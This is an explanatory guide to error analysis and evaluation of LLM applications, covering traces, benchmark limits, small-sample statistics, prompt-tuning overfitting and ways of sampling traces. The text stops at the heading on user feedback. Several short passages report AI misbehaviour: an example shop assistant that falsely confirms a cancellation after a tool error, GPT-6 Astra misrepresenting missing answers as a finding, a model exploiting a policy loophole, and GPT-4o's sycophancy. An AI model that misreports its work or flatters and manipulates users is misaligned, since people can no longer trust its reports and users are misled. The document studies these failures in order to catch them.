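# Evaluating LLM applications through error analysis of real user inputs

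## What does it mean to analyse the errors of an LLM application?

Error analysis is a method for finding out how a software product built on a large language model (LLM) fails its users. An LLM is a program that has learned from very large amounts of text how to continue or answer text; ChatGPT and Claude are chat products built on LLMs. The product's team reads a sample of real interactions, writes down what went wrong in each, sorts the notes into recurring kinds of failure and counts how often each kind occurs. The counts help the team decide what to repair and what to test afterwards.

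An LLM application contains more than the model. Developers write a prompt, the standing instructions that go to the model with every request. Many also add retrieval and tools. Retrieval is a search step that fetches relevant documents and puts them into the prompt. Tools are functions the model can call to look up information or take an action, such as issuing a refund. Ordinary code connects the parts. A failure can start in any of them, and the user usually sees only the final message.

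### One interaction, recorded in full

A hypothetical assistant cancels orders for an online shop. A customer asks it to cancel the headphones she ordered yesterday. The application retrieves the shop's policy, which lets customers cancel anything that has not left the warehouse. The model calls an order look-up tool, which returns order 1182 for headphones, placed yesterday, and order 1175 for a headphone case, placed last week. The model then calls the cancellation tool with number 1175. The tool returns an error because the case has already shipped. The model writes to the customer that her order is cancelled and that she will get her refund within five days.

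A trace is the full record of an interaction like this one: the user's messages, the model's outputs, the tool calls and their results, and the retrieved documents. Machine-learning consultant Hamel Husain and computer scientist Shreya Shankar warn in their Q&A *AI Evals* that vendors of monitoring software define the word differently, so counts of traces from two tools may not be comparable.

The assistant's last message is polite and on topic, so anyone who judged only that message would pass it. The trace shows that the assistant used the wrong order number and confirmed the cancellation after an error. In *Standout Ideas from Lesson 3 and Chapter 4 of the Course Reader*, notes from a course that Husain and Shankar teach, Bakshi (2025) recommends working on whole traces because many errors show up only in context and one mistake often sets off others. The two mistakes here are also partly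 independent. If the model had picked the right order, the cancellation would have gone through and the confirmation would have been true. The model's habit of confirming without checking would then have stayed hidden until another request failed.

Even a trace can leave out what actually happened. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the trace, which it usually calls the transcript, from the outcome, which is the state of the world afterwards. A flight-booking agent may end by saying it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the database contains a reservation. In the shop example, the outcome is that the headphones are still on their way to someone who no longer wants them.

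### Benchmarks and product evals

An eval is a repeatable test that gives an AI system an input and scores what it does. For the shop, the input could be the customer's request and a test account with the same two orders. The assistant passes if, at the end, the test database shows order 1182 as cancelled and order 1175 as unchanged, and the closing message agrees with the database.

The word "evals" also covers benchmarks, which compare general-purpose models on shared tasks. For example, GPQA Diamond consists of graduate-level science questions, and Terminal-Bench consists of tasks for an agent using a command line. A product eval tests one application, with its own prompt, tools, data and code. OpenAI's *How evals drive the next chapter in AI for businesses* (2025) makes the same distinction between "frontier" and "contextual" evals. OpenAI's *Evaluation best practices* notes that "evals"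 can also refer to standard numerical scores such as ROUGE, which measures how much an output's wording overlaps with a reference text. ROUGE would work badly for the shop because a false confirmation can have exactly the same wording as a true one.

A high benchmark score is weak evidence that the assistant cancels the right order. The most obvious reason, which Husain and Shankar give for a similar cancellation agent, is that the benchmarks have no access to the company's systems. The mistake in the invented trace depended on one customer having two similar orders, on how the look-up tool listed them, and perhaps on a prompt with no instructions for what to do after an error. A model can answer every question in GPQA Diamond without encountering any of these conditions.

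Some benchmarks are closer to real applications. τ²-bench simulates conversations in settings such as retail support and airline booking, with one model as the customer and another as the agent. For a shop, a good score there is better evidence than a good score in physics, but the policies, tools, customers and standard of success are still not the shop's own. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 "failed" a flight-booking task on τ²-bench after finding a loophole in the airline's policy that gave the customer a better result. One business might welcome that while another might call it a breach of the rules, so no shared benchmark can score it correctly for both.

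The more steps a request takes, the further an application's success rate can fall below the model's success rate on each separate skill. Suppose the shop's assistant has to understand the request, find the order, call the tool correctly and report the result. If it gets each step right 95% of the time, independently of the others, it handles only 0.95⁴, or about 81%, of requests properly.

An agent's benchmark score also depends on the software around the model and the grading rules. Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a benchmark in which agents try to reproduce published research results. An Anthropic researcher then found ambiguous tasks, tasks that nobody could reproduce exactly, and a grader that rejected "96.12" because it expected "96.124991…". The score rose to 95% after these problems were fixed and the model was run with less restrictive software. Benchmarks are still useful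 to product teams, and Husain and Shankar recommend them for choosing a promising model to start from.

### The cycle in outline

Suppose the shop's team draws 100 traces at random from last month's traffic. Someone who knows the business reads each from start to end and writes a short note wherever something went wrong, such as "told her it was cancelled, tool had returned an error". The team groups notes that describe the same problem into failure modes, which are specific, recurring ways the application goes wrong, and counts the traces that contain each. Perhaps 9 contain a false confirmation and 4 a wrong order. A failure mode's prevalence is the share of all traces that contain it, so the estimate for false confirmations is 9%. The team then fixes what matters most, considering both frequency and harm. It might change the code so that no confirmation goes out until the tool reports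 success. Some failures also warrant an automatic check that runs after every later change, but plain bugs only need fixing. The team later draws and reads a new sample, because new versions and new users bring new failures.

### From sociology: notes before categories

The reading and grouping come from qualitative social research. In 1967 the sociologists Barney Glaser and Anselm Strauss published *The Discovery of Grounded Theory*. Grounded theory is a procedure for building an explanation from observations instead of starting with a theory and looking for confirmation. Glaser and Strauss wanted to show that qualitative work could be rigorous, at a time when researchers mostly judged it by the standards of quantitative science (Rieger, 2018, *Discriminating among grounded theory approaches*).

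Strauss's later textbook with Juliet Corbin, *Basics of qualitative research* (1990), set out the procedure in stages. *Grounded Theory Research* (Corbin and Strauss, 1990) is an article that gives a compact version. In open coding, the researcher breaks the material into incidents, compares them and labels them. If a patient tells an interviewer that he spreads his activities over the morning and rests between shaving and bathing, the researcher might label this "pacing", and use the label again for similar incidents. The researcher may then group pacing, resting and watching one's diet under a category such as strategies for controlling an illness. In axial coding, the researcher relates a category to its subcategories by looking at the conditions under which something happens, what people do and what follows. The researcher checks each proposed link against further data.

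LLM developers use these terms more loosely. They use "open coding" to mean writing free-text notes on traces without predefined categories, and "axial coding" to mean grouping those notes into defined failure modes. For Corbin and Strauss, this grouping already begins during open coding. The looser usage also omits a useful requirement of theirs, that a heading over similar items is not a category until the researcher has worked out when the thing occurs and with what consequences. By that standard, "order problems" is only a heading, while "picks the older order when a customer has two similar ones, so that the unwanted item still ships" is much closer to a category, and a developer can act on it.

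Strauss and Corbin's 1990 textbook on grounded theory caused a rift with Glaser, who, Rieger writes, attacked its approach as too prescriptive. Critics of their method argue that applying a ready-made scheme early in the analysis can force observations into preconceived ideas. A product team that starts with a ready-made list of metrics, such as "hallucination" and "toxicity", runs the same risk.

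### From machine learning: the tally

Counting errors comes from a different tradition. Corbin and Strauss allowed counting but were wary of it, because a researcher who is counting may miss new kinds of event. They also weren't trying to generalise to a population, whereas a product team usually is, because it wants to know how often its users meet a problem.

Machine-learning engineers had their own habit of counting mistakes, and Andrew Ng, a computer scientist and prominent teacher of the field, gave it a simple form. Ng (2022), in *Machine Learning Yearning*, a draft textbook that had circulated since 2018, starts with a program that recognises cats in pictures and is right 90% of the time. It mistakes some dogs for cats, and a colleague proposes a month of work on dogs. Ng's advice is to look first at 100 pictures that the program got wrong. If 5 of them are dogs, a perfect solution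 to the dog problem removes at most 5% of the errors:

maximum gain in accuracy = error rate × share of errors in the category = 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.005

If 5 of 100 misclassified pictures are dogs, a month of work on dog pictures would raise accuracy from 90% to 90.5% at best. If 50 are dogs, accuracy could reach 95%, and the month may be well spent. Checking the 100 pictures takes under two hours at a minute each.

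Ng does this in a spreadsheet with a row for each picture, a column for each suspected cause and a space for comments, and adds columns as he finds new causes. In one of his examples, 8% of the errors involve dogs, 43% lions and other great cats, and 61% blurry pictures. The total exceeds 100% because a picture can belong in more than one column, such as a blurry picture of a lion. Another column records pictures that a human labelled wrongly. These make up 6% of the errors in the example, which hardly matters while the program is wrong 10% of the time. If the program improves until it is wrong only 2% of the time, the same faulty labels account for 30% of its apparent errors.

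Error analysis works somewhat differently for LLM applications. A cat detector's test pictures are labelled, so a computer can pick out the mistakes before anyone looks at them. Most LLM applications have no labelled answers, so someone has to read both good and bad traces to find the failures. The percentages therefore mean different things, because Ng's figures are shares of the errors, while prevalence is a share of all interactions. For example, dogs mistaken for cats make up 5% of the cat detector's errors but only 0.5% of all its pictures.

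Andrew Ng compared the errors of yes-or-no programs with those of LLM systems in two letters in his newsletter, The Batch, in October 2025. In *Improve Agentic Performance with Evals and Error Analysis, Part 1*, he writes that a program that answers yes or no can be wrong in only two ways, whereas an LLM system that enters invoices into a database may get the due date, amount or currency wrong, or confuse the payer's address with the biller's. He therefore recommends building a quick prototype and reading a handful of outputs before choosing what to measure.

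Ng's letters, which also promote one of his courses, use "error analysis" somewhat differently from Husain and Shankar. Ng uses it to mean finding causes. His example in *Improve Agentic Performance with Evals and Error Analysis, Part 2* is an agent that searches the web and writes reports. The analyst reads its traces to learn which step most often falls short of what a person would have done. Husain and Shankar tell reviewers to record whatever makes the product less useful, and to look for causes only after the team has decided which problems to fix. They advise this because, in their experience, people who postpone the diagnosis write better notes and get through more traces.

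### How the method reached LLM developers

Husain and Shankar did much to popularise the combined method among developers of LLM products from 2024 onwards, through guides, talks and teaching. Husain draws on consulting work for more than 30 companies. *A Field Guide to Rapidly Improving AI Products* (Husain, 2025) describes the routine at Nurture Boss, which makes an assistant for the apartment-rental business. The team kept a spreadsheet with a row for each conversation, wrote open-ended notes, had an LLM draft a list of failure modes from them, and then labelled the rows and counted each failure mode. The routine combines notes like a sociologist's with a spreadsheet like Ng's. Husain makes little claim to novelty. His slides for *The Revenge of the Data Scientist* equate error analysis with exploratory data analysis, the statistician's custom of looking through data before modelling it.

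The two also have a commercial interest in evals, because they sell a course on the subject. Podcasts Distilled's *Why AI evals are the hottest new skill for product builders* (2025), a summary of a podcast interview, introduces them as creators of the top course on evals at Maven, an online teaching platform. They say they have taught more than 5,000 engineers and product managers. They also caution that their answers are "sharp opinions about what works in most cases".

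OpenAI and Anthropic give related advice. OpenAI tells business leaders that reviewing 50 to 100 outputs from an early version will produce a list of error types and their frequencies, and calls this error analysis. In May 2026, it added a worked example to its *Evals* collection on using traces and evals to improve an agent. Anthropic suggests starting with 20 to 50 simple test tasks drawn from real failures, and its engineers do not trust a score until someone has read some of the transcripts behind it.

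OpenAI and Anthropic recommend defining success earlier than Husain and Shankar do. OpenAI's primer starts with experts writing down what "great" looks like, and Anthropic recommends building evals for planned abilities before the agent has them. Husain and Shankar prefer to hold back a detailed list of criteria until reviewers have read some examples, because people with a checklist tend to overlook problems that are not on it. Both companies draw on experience with their own products and customers, and neither guide compares teams that read their traces with teams that did not.

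## Why do tests on a few hand-picked cases mislead?

Many developers test an LLM application by hand long before anyone reads its traces. They type in some requests, look at the answers and adjust the prompt. Suppose the developer of the shop's assistant writes 20 requests this way and, after some work on the prompt, the assistant handles 18 of them. That 90% is an unreliable estimate of the share of customers' requests it will handle, for four reasons. Twenty cases is a small sample, and the developer's requests may be unlike the customers'. The developer also changed the prompt to make these particular cases pass. Finally, each case ran only once, and the assistant may respond differently to the same request the next time. Writing more cases of the same sort helps only with the small sample size.

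### What 20 cases can establish

Suppose, generously, that the 20 requests were a random sample of last month's traffic. A score of 18 out of 20 would still be compatible with a wide range of true pass rates. A 95% confidence interval expresses that range: it comes from a procedure that captures the true rate in about 95% of repeated samples. The formula in most introductory textbooks, p ± 1.96√(p(1 − p)/n), gives 77% to 103% here, and no pass rate can exceed 100%. The Wilson interval behaves better with small samples and with rates near 0% or 100%:

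(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed pass rate, n is the number of cases and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With p = 0.9 and n = 20, the interval runs from about 70% to 97%, so the assistant might be failing anywhere from 3 to 30 customers in 100.

A perfect score on a few cases can also hide a substantial failure rate. If the true failure rate is f, the chance of 20 passes in a row is (1 − f)²⁰. That chance drops to 5% when f is about 14%, so a team that saw no failures in 20 random cases still cannot rule out a failure rate of nearly one in seven. This upper limit is roughly 3/n, which gives 15% for 20 cases and 3% for 100. Some uncertainty remains even in larger tests. In *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a Google benchmark of easy questions, fourteen models solved at least one question in all 136 groups, and the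 Wilson interval around that 100% still starts at 97.3%.

Comparisons between two versions are less reliable than they look. Suppose the developer rewords the prompt and the score rises from 16 to 18 because two cases that used to fail now pass. If the rewording had no effect and the results vary by chance, each of those two cases was as likely to switch from pass to fail as from fail to pass, so both would switch to a pass one time in four.

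The developer also wants to know which failures exist at all. If a failure has prevalence p, the chance that n random traces contain no example of it is (1 − p)ⁿ:

| Prevalence of the failure | Absent from 20 traces | Absent from 50 | Absent from 100 | Absent from 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12% | 0.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 5% | 36% | 8% | 0.6% | under 0.1% |
| 1% | 82% | 61% | 37% | 5% |

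More than a third of random samples of 20 traces will miss a failure that affects one customer in 20. To have a 95% chance of seeing a failure at least once, a team needs 59 random traces if the failure occurs in 5% of traces, and 299 if it occurs in 1%.

### Hand-picked cases lack even this guarantee

These figures all depend on random sampling. The 0.95 in 0.95²⁰ is the chance that a randomly drawn trace is free of the failure, and it doesn't apply to cases a developer made up. Suppose 5% of the shop's customers have two similar orders, and the assistant always cancels the wrong one. If the developer's test accounts have only one order each, because those are the quickest to set up, the tests would always miss the failure, whether there were 20 cases or 2,000.

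For the same reason, the Wilson interval of 70% to 97% does not apply to the developer's own 18 out of 20. At best, it would estimate the pass rate on the kinds of request this developer tends to think of. The score will be too low if the developer collects awkward edge cases, and too high if they test whatever worked in the demo. Weighting the cases by how common each kind of request is can help, but it cannot account for kinds that nobody thought to include.

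### How real requests differ from test inputs

The available comparisons suggest that developers and benchmark builders often aren't good at guessing what users send, which is why these problems matter.

Coding benchmarks tend to give more detail than real users do. SWE-bench is a family of benchmarks that give a coding agent a problem report from a public software project and then run the project's tests on the agent's repair. *RealSWE* (2026) compares 1,229 of these reports with 718 requests that users actually wrote, sorting both by the kinds of information they contain. Two types of request that state the problem and little else ("Server crashes on empty input, fix it.") make up 88% of the real requests but only 7% of the benchmark's. The benchmark's reports often include steps for reproducing the bug and details of the user's system, which real users seldom supply. They are also more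 formal, with 85% of the prompts in one version of SWE-bench and all of them in the other written in a formal style. The two groups show no consistent difference on other dimensions, such as how certain the writer sounds.

SWE-bench's problems are real reports that people wrote to a project's maintainers, who need detail before they can act. Real text written for a different reader can evidently be as unrepresentative as made-up text. *RealSWE* infers that benchmarks probably overestimate how well models code in practice. That is plausible, since an agent with less information has to guess more, but counting what requests contain doesn't measure how much the missing information affects success.

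Hand-picked cases can differ from real requests in subject as well as form. *LLM Benchmark-User Need Misalignment for Climate Change* (2026) compares climate benchmarks with questions people ask LLMs. The benchmarks focus on climate science and looking up facts, while users more often want knowledge they can apply and a structured explanation. The real questions are also a biased sample, because they come from people who agreed to share their conversations, mostly English speakers.

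*How People Use ChatGPT*, by Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, found that practical guidance, seeking information and writing together account for nearly 80% of conversations with ChatGPT, a general-purpose product. Computer programming accounts for a relatively small share. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* puts the sample at 1.5 million conversations. The study looked at use, not benchmarks, but its results suggest that the hard science questions and programming tasks in GPQA Diamond, Terminal-Bench and SWE-bench differ from what most people use ChatGPT for.

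The mix of uses also changes over time. *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, the United Nations University's summary of the research, reports that information seeking grew from 14% to 24% of use while writing fell from 36% to 24%. An evaluation set that matched the earlier traffic would have ended up with one and a half times the later share of writing. These figures are averages for ChatGPT, so a shop or a bank would have to look at its own logs.

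Tests drawn from logs can still mislead if somebody then filters them. *K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of real requests to scientific agents, reviews several earlier test sets drawn from logs. WildBench took 1,024 tasks from more than a million chats, but its builders selected challenging ones. RealClawBench rebuilt 281 tasks from developers' sessions with agents and aimed to keep the original mix, but kept only tasks for which someone could write an automatic check. Both filters have good practical reasons, but a team should expect a score on either set to differ from the success rate on the traffic the tasks came from. For instance, the best of 14 models solved 65.8% of RealClawBench, but that score doesn't measure performance on the tasks that were too open-ended to check.

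### When benchmark scores and real work disagree

A model can lead on benchmarks and still fall short at a particular job. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into one index. It also gives models tasks from its own office, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and grades the results by the standard it applies to employees. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of the six models tested met that standard, including the two that top the index.

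*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an earlier round in which the top-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%, yet Epoch would have rejected or revised their work on every task if a person had submitted it. Hong and colleagues suggest that benchmark scores differ from performance on real work because benchmark builders favour tasks that are easy to grade, and AI companies sometimes train their models towards particular benchmarks. On Epoch's tasks, the models did better when the job was clearly defined, as in coding, and worse when it called for judgement. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on other models' output so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented the missing answers as a key finding about those models.

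Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that in October GPT-6 Astra shared first place on the index, while Claude Fable 5.1 ranked lower, tied with Gemini 4 Argon. GPT-6 Astra's lead over Fable 5.1 disappeared on Epoch's own work. But that round had only 11 tasks, so if each counts equally, a single task is worth about 9 points. Epoch also removed a chart-making task because a model could now do it acceptably most of the time, so the remaining tasks are harder than the work Epoch actually does. The result is good evidence that model rankings can differ between an index and a particular workplace, but much weaker evidence about which model is better at research work in general.

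### Vibe-testing

People who distrust benchmarks often try models themselves, a habit known as vibe-testing. Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2026) studied it in *From Feelings to Metrics*, using a survey, a collection of public model comparisons and an experiment.

The researchers recruited 51 volunteers for the survey through social media. Of these, 82% had vibe-tested a model, and 86% had come across one that felt significantly different from what its benchmark scores suggested. The most common methods were trying tasks from their own work and comparing two models' answers side by side. When judging answers, 92% said they considered correctness, 59% clarity and 41% fit with their way of working. Only 6% were non-technical, so the percentages are weak evidence about ordinary users.

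The researchers then gathered 40 public comparisons from YouTube, Reddit, blogs and news sites, used LLMs to extract the individual tests, and checked the results by hand. They concluded that people who vibe-test personalise both the request and the standard by which they judge the answer.

The experiment used 100 problems from each of two coding benchmarks. A model rewrote them to suit four imagined users, from a beginner student to an advanced developer. A control condition used the same problems, reworded with nothing personal added. LLMs then compared the answers of two models from the imagined user's point of view. If only one answer was correct, it won. Otherwise, the LLMs chose based on qualities such as clarity and tone.

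On one of the benchmarks, GPT-5.1 beat the smaller GPT-OSS-20B for the beginner only 3% of the time with the original problems and 6% with the neutral rewording, but 77% with the personalised problems. For the advanced developer, its win rate fell instead, from 91% to 58%. Not every pair of models showed such a large change. Qwen3-32B beat a smaller model from the same family 54% of the time for the beginner with both the original and the personalised problems.

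The control makes it unlikely that rewording alone caused the swings. It doesn't isolate which part of the personalisation did, because the rewrites changed length, context, constraints and requested style all at once. The judging is a bigger worry, because some of the effect may come from bias in the LLM judges. Human annotators mostly agreed with them on the original problems, but agreement on the personalised ones was low and, as Itzhak and colleagues acknowledge, inconclusive.

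Still, it is useful for a product team to separate the request from the standard used to judge the response. A developer who vibe-tests chooses both to suit themselves. That works well for someone choosing a coding assistant for their own use. But the developer of the shop's assistant differs from its customers, because the developer knows the names of its tools, writes clear requests and isn't waiting for a refund.

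### Tuning the prompt until the cases pass

Even a fair set of cases loses its value if a developer keeps adjusting the prompt against it, partly because some prompts score well by luck. Suppose the assistant handles each of the 20 requests correctly 80% of the time, whatever the wording of the prompt. The developer tries ten wordings, runs the 20 cases once with each and keeps the best. Any one wording has about a 21% chance of scoring 18 or more, so the chance that at least one of the ten does is 1 − 0.794¹⁰, or about 90%. The developer will then most likely report a pass rate of 90% or higher, even though the assistant's true rate is still 80%.

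Tuning can also produce a real improvement on a test case that doesn't carry over to other customers. Suppose one case is a customer who wants to cancel the headphones she ordered yesterday, and the assistant picks last week's order. The developer adds a line to the prompt telling the assistant to use the most recent order if the customer mentions yesterday, and the case passes. Then another customer writes, "I decided yesterday that I don't want the lamp I bought last week," and the assistant cancels her newest order. The score went up by one, but the added line causes a new failure that no case in the set tests for.

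Anthropic warns of a related problem with test sets that cover only one side of a behaviour. If the agent should search the web in every case, a prompt that makes it search every time will get full marks. Anthropic recommends also including cases in which the agent should not search.

The usual protection against these problems is to hide some cases from whoever does the tuning. Kelly and colleagues published only about a fifth of their 544 questions and kept the rest private so that developers can't fit their models to them. A product team can do the same, although the hidden cases gradually become less useful too if the team checks the score after every change.

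### One run of a system that varies

An LLM usually chooses its words partly at random, so the same request can succeed on one run and fail on the next. Evaluators describe this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds, and pass^k, the chance that all k succeed. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that succeeds 75% of the time. Its pass@3 is 1 − 0.25³, or about 98%, and its pass^3 is 0.75³, or about 42%.

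A developer who reruns a failed case until it passes and then marks it as passed is unintentionally measuring pass@k, the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds. Customers, however, get only the first run. If three customers send this agent the same request, the chance that all three get what they asked for is 42%.

*Humanity's First Exam* shows how much a single run can miss, even on easy tasks. One of its questions asks how many coffee mugs in the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The benchmark has 136 groups of four closely related questions, and Kelly and colleagues ran each question six times on 18 models. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single run. The researchers also estimated how often a model would get all 16 answers right if it answered each of a group's four questions four times. The average for the same five models was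 85.8%. This measure is strict, since a question answered correctly in five of six runs contributes a factor of only 1/3, because just 5 of the 15 ways to choose four runs exclude the wrong answer.

The 85.8% is still higher than the roughly 60% of groups that would pass all 16 runs if each run were independently right 96.9% of the time. The gap means that a model gets most questions right every time and a few wrong almost every time. Averaged over all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong in all six runs, and the other half from questions that it sometimes got right. Repeating a test uncovers the occasional failures, while a question that the model always gets wrong shows up on the first run if it is in the test set and is missed otherwise.

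The choice of wording can therefore determine whether a test reveals a failure. For the 12 best models, 61% to 85% of the groups with any failure had failures on only one of the four questions. In one group about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. Models answered that variant wrong in 78 of 108 runs, while the other three questions together produced 11 wrong answers. A developer who tested only one of those three would have had little reason to suspect a problem.

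These rates are higher than a product team should expect from ordinary easy requests, because the benchmark includes only questions that at least one model had already failed. The questions also involve no tools or conversation, and an agent that takes many steps has more opportunities to vary.

Running the same cases more times doesn't replace testing more cases. GPT-6.2 Astra's single-run score of 97.8% comes from 3,264 runs. If those runs were independent, the margin of error would be about half a percentage point, but Kelly and colleagues report 1.5 points because they account for the fact that related questions and repeated runs tend to give similar results. Likewise, a team that runs 20 cases five times each gets 100 results and a much better idea of how the assistant handles those 20 requests, but not of how it handles others.

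### When a small set is enough

Anthropic recommends starting with 20 to 50 tasks because early changes to an agent tend to have large effects, which show up in small samples. It adds that more mature agents may need larger sets of harder tasks.

A team whose assistant fails half the time can learn a lot from 20 test cases, but the same 20 will be nearly useless later, when the remaining improvements are small. Suppose the team compares two versions on separate random samples and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level. It needs roughly 20 cases per version to detect a rise in the pass rate from 50% to 90%, and about 1,350 per version to detect a rise from 90% to 93%. Running both versions on the same cases reduces these numbers, but the smaller improvement still takes far more cases to detect.

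Small hand-picked sets are also good for catching a known failure when it returns. If the assistant once confirmed a cancellation after an error, the team can keep that case and run it several times after every change. The case does not have to come from a random sample, because the team is not using it to estimate anything about its users as a whole.

Anthropic advises taking the tasks from real failures, such as those in the bug tracker and the support queue. This solves much of the problem of unrealistic inputs, but a set made entirely of past failures can't show how common failures are. It also favours problems that users notice and bother to report. A customer who receives a false confirmation may complain when the headphones arrive, but one who gets slightly wrong advice about the returns policy may never find out.

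### The sycophancy episode

An episode at OpenAI in April 2025 supports another kind of informal testing. In its own account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI says it began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, on April 24. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. Besides flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

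Before the launch, OpenAI ran offline evals, which use stored inputs and no live users. It also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their ratings and behaviour with those of other users. Both sets of results looked good, but some of the company's expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI launched the update anyway because users seemed to like it, and later said this was the wrong decision. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about LLMs, thought the biggest mistake was trusting the evals and the A/B test over the testers. OpenAI has since committed to blocking launches based on such qualitative signals, even when the A/B results are good.

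The problem with the A/B test was what it measured, since it had enough cases and they were real requests from real users. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, so a sycophantic model can do well on thumbs-up ratings and side-by-side comparisons. The update's training had also rewarded the model for thumbs-up ratings, so training and testing had the same weakness. None of OpenAI's pre-launch evals tracked sycophancy. A large random sample of real use doesn't help if the score doesn't measure the failure, but people who read the outputs without a fixed score in mind have at least a chance of noticing it.

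OpenAI's experience with a sycophantic ChatGPT update gives less support to a developer who tests with 20 made-up requests. OpenAI's testers were experienced model designers who knew the company's written principles for model behaviour and spent significant time with each new model. Even they did not explicitly flag sycophancy in this update, and some were more concerned about its tone and style. They also could not tell how many users would encounter the problem. Part of the difficulty was that people had begun to ask ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which OpenAI had seen much less of a year earlier.

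OpenAI does not report how often its testers had a similar feeling about updates that turned out to be fine, so it is hard to know how much weight the feeling deserved at the time. Blocking every launch that makes someone uneasy would delay good updates, but ignoring the unease in this case did harm. A less disruptive response is to read a sample of the new version's conversations and find out exactly what is wrong.

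## Which interactions should a team read?

Suppose the shop's assistant handled 10,000 conversations last month and the team has time to read 200. How the team chooses them affects which failures it can find and whether it can estimate how common they are. Choosing conversations that are likely to contain failures helps the team find more of them but gives a poor estimate of their frequency. Husain and Shankar (2025), in *How can I efficiently sample production traces for review?*, order the common methods from the most exploratory, random sampling, to the most targeted, reading conversations that users complained about. They advise new teams to start with the more exploratory methods and rely more on targeted signals as they learn where the failures are.

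### Random and stratified samples

To draw a random sample, the team lists all the month's traces and picks from them with a random-number generator, so that each has the same chance of being chosen. The latest 200 traces are not a random sample, because they may all come from one Friday evening. A random sample can turn up any kind of failure, including kinds nobody has thought of, and the share of failures in it is a fair estimate of their share in the whole month. However, the team spends most of its reading time on ordinary conversations and may miss rare failures.

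The list may be incomplete. Las-Casas, Papakerashvili and colleagues (2019) write in *Sifter* that most monitoring frameworks for cloud systems keep only a random sample of traces to reduce costs. If the shop's software keeps one trace in 100, there is an 82% chance that a failure affecting 20 customers won't appear in the stored traces. Sifter, the tool the paper describes, deliberately keeps a more varied selection, so a random draw from the traces stored by a tool like this is not a random sample of the traffic.

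Stratified sampling divides the traffic by something the team already records, such as language or type of customer, and draws at random within each group. If 2% of the shop's conversations are with business customers, 200 random traces will include about four of these conversations, whereas a stratified sample can include 40. This helps with small groups the team already knows about, but not with failures that occur across all the groups. For example, every language group probably includes customers with two similar orders, so stratifying by language won't bring in more of them.

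### Clusters

Clustering forms the groups from the traces themselves. Software turns each trace into a list of numbers and groups similar traces together. The numbers may represent the meaning of the trace's text or simple features such as the number of tool calls. The reviewer then reads a few traces from each cluster. Fonseca and colleagues proposed a version of this for cloud systems, where random sampling filled much of the sample with normal runs and missed rare faulty ones. In an LLM application, clustering can reveal requests that nobody had a category for, such as customers asking the shop's assistant to write a gift message.

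The choice of features determines which failures clustering hides. Clustering on the assistant's last message would group identically worded true and false confirmations together, and the reviewer might read only true ones. Clustering on tool call results could separate the two kinds.

### Extreme values

Another simple method is to sort the traces by length, latency or number of retries and read those at the top. Length is somewhat related to trouble. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) studied a coding assistant that Google's developers use. Conversations in which the developers sounded negative averaged about 10 turns, compared with 6 for positive conversations and 4 for neutral ones.

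In *Signals*, Chen, Hafeez and Paracha (2026) compared three ways of picking conversations from public runs of τ-bench (the predecessor of τ²-bench), where a model plays the customer. They picked 100 conversations each way and mixed them together. Three experts judged whether each conversation gave a developer enough evidence for at least one idea for improving the agent. By majority vote, 54% of the randomly picked conversations did, compared with 74% of those picked for having at least 10 customer messages and 82% of those picked using a set of signals such as rephrased requests and repeated tool calls. Simple rules can detect these signals without calling a model.

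At those rates, a team would have to read about 93 random conversations, or 61 picked by the signals, to find 50 useful ones. The signals did only slightly better than choosing by length alone, and the difference could be due to chance. The experts agreed only moderately with one another, and simulated customers may show frustration less often than real ones. Chen and colleagues work at DigitalOcean, a cloud company.

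Sorting by extreme values misses failures in short, smooth conversations. In the shop's false confirmation, the customer wrote once, the assistant replied promptly and the conversation ended. Husain and Shankar also point out that some extreme values have nothing to do with quality. A conversation may be long just because the customer is buying a lot.

### Flags from a classifier

A classifier here is any program that separates likely failures from other traces, such as an LLM judge or an eval the team already has. The team runs it on all the traffic and reads the traces it flags. This collects examples of a known failure efficiently, but Husain and Shankar warn that it favours problems the classifier can already detect.

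A flag can miss most of the errors. *EviSearch* (2026) describes a system that fills in tables with results from clinical trials and uses disagreement between two AI agents to flag entries for a person to check. The flagged entries made up 15.6% of the table and contained 40% of its errors, more than twice the share expected from a random selection of the same size. The other 60% of the errors were in entries with no flag.

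Classifiers also vary widely in quality. Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, built LLM "scanners" to find flaws such as an answer that the agent could look up. Depending on the model and the type of flaw, a single scanner caught between 17% and 93% of the cases that human graders confirmed. On CVE-Bench, a security benchmark, the scanners wrongly flagged almost every transcript for improper access to answers, probably because the tasks involve looking for hidden information.

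A variant is to read the traces the classifier is least sure about. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) calls this low-confidence sampling and uses the model's self-reported confidence. This method finds borderline cases but misses mistakes the model makes with high confidence.

### Feedback from users

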